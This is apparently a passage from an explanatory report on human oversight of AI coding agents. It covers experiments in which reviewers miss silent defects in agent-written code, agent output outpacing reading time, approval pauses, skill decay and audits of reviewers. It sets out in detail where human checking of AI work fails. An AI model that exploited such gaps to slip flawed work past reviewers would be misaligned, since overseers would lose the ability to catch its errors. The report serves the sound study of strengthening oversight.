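| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The share of defects people fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, which suggests that repeated use had not simply made them complacent. They checked about as often as before, but were better at recognising the defects they came across. Before the second round, though, they had learned which of their solutions were wrong, feedback that few people get so quickly and reliably on the work they approve at the office. One participant said that learning this made them suspect a trap.

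Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had left a defect unfixed. They reported a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 unfixed silent defects that had a confidence rating. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

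A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time, but the evidence is weak. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well with silent defects before and after they had seen a failed check.

Programming skill seemed to help people fix the silent defects more than familiarity with agents did. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. But if the pattern holds, people who lose their programming skill, or never acquire it, will be worse at overseeing agents that write code.

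The experiment shows that people who are actively checking can still miss a defect because they check the wrong thing. It lasted a single session, so it can't show whether months of using agents would make people worse.

### More output than anyone can read

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study checked one short program at a time. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

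Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that this reading time is estimated from the average amount of text per session rather than measured. The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because nobody has to read every intermediate note, but it may be too low in another, because checking a page takes longer than reading it.

An employee who has four hours to check work that takes 20 hours to read can read a fifth of it. If mistakes are spread evenly, they will come across about a fifth of them and recognise fewer. They can do better by choosing what to read, which takes some knowledge of where mistakes are likely or serious. Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show them what their agents are doing.

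Some people who work with AI no longer read much code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

People's attention limits both how fast agents work and how well people check them. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein observes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may do much less harm than a bad approval, so a company that treats waiting as the main problem could push people to approve things faster than they can judge them.

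### Pauses and better interfaces

Mitchell and colleagues suggest slowing people down at important moments. A user might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, a 30-second pause each time would take an hour and 40 minutes, while pausing only for the ten riskiest requests would take five minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that adds pauses everywhere can expect users to look for ways around them.

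A pause gives people time but doesn't tell them what to check. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces could help by showing which requirements the tests don't cover, though they haven't evaluated this. In the billing task, a note that no test included a refund would have helped reviewers find the defect. But if the agent that overlooked refunds also writes the note, it may overlook them again.

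Mitchell and colleagues would also have an agent present related changes together once it finishes a unit of work, so that users can judge the changes as a whole. They recommend checking the agent's summary against the log of what it did. This would restore some of the context that users lose while the agent works, but it would also give them more to read.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar regular practice for people who work with AI. Such practice may be hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, between a quarter and a third of the people they had told to work without AI used it anyway.

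Gan and Gan use an economic model to show why a company might cut practice even if it bears the full cost of its mistakes. The reason is that the better an automated checker is, the less people's skill adds while the checker works. In their simulation, a company with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and its staff do no routine practice. When the checker first fails, the staff detect 21.5% of errors. A company with the worst checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails.

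These figures depend on the numbers Gan and Gan chose for the model. The company with the best checker still misses fewer errors over the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0%, because its checker usually works. Cutting practice can therefore be reasonable even if it leaves a company badly prepared for a failure.

A company also can't wait for a failure and then retrain people. Suppose staff lose 10% of their ability each month, and new training starts to help only in the fifth month. If the company needs an ability of 1 in each of the first four months, its staff must start with at least 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. If they start at 1, they fall to about 0.73 by the fourth month.

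### Testing the people who approve

A company can test its reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many they catch. Gan and Gan advise counting false alarms as well, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant, which is a weakness when AI errors follow no fixed pattern.

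Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding instead, with something like an oral exam for staff at AI laboratories. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain how it works and why they made their choices. They couldn't have AI answer for them. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could.

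Auditors could examine a random sample of projects instead of every one. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more.

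A team could pass such an audit and still miss mistakes. For example, a programmer may explain the design of a billing system perfectly but never test whether refunds work. The audit would also require only one person on the team to understand each part, and that person may not be the one who approves the agent's changes. Planted errors test whether reviewers catch mistakes, so the two kinds of test would work better together. It is also unclear whether competing laboratories would agree to stop a release because nobody could explain it.

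### Skills that people can let go

This practice and testing takes time, and some skills aren't worth that time. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because people can easily correct a syntax error with AI or a web search. They expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread.

Gan and Gan say that a company may need little or no human skill in reserve if another good check remains, if the work can safely wait, or if outside experts can arrive in time. For example, a clinic whose AI stops working could postpone a routine colonoscopy. But the doctors may also need their skill while the AI works, to find what it misses. A company can safely lose a skill only if its people can do without it both when the AI works and when it stops working.

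The skill also mustn't be a step towards another one that people still need. One version of the economic model in *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) assumes that basic and advanced skills keep their value while AI replaces the range between them. That may describe some jobs, but people usually gain advanced skills by working through the middle range. If employers no longer pay for that stage, somebody else has to, or fewer people will become advanced.

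Junior staff may also be learning less from their colleagues. Anthropic reports that its employees now turn first to Claude with questions they used to ask each other, and that some see fewer chances for mentoring. Associates may need to write legal memos themselves to learn to judge them, whereas engineers can learn to judge the design of a bridge without ever using a slide rule.
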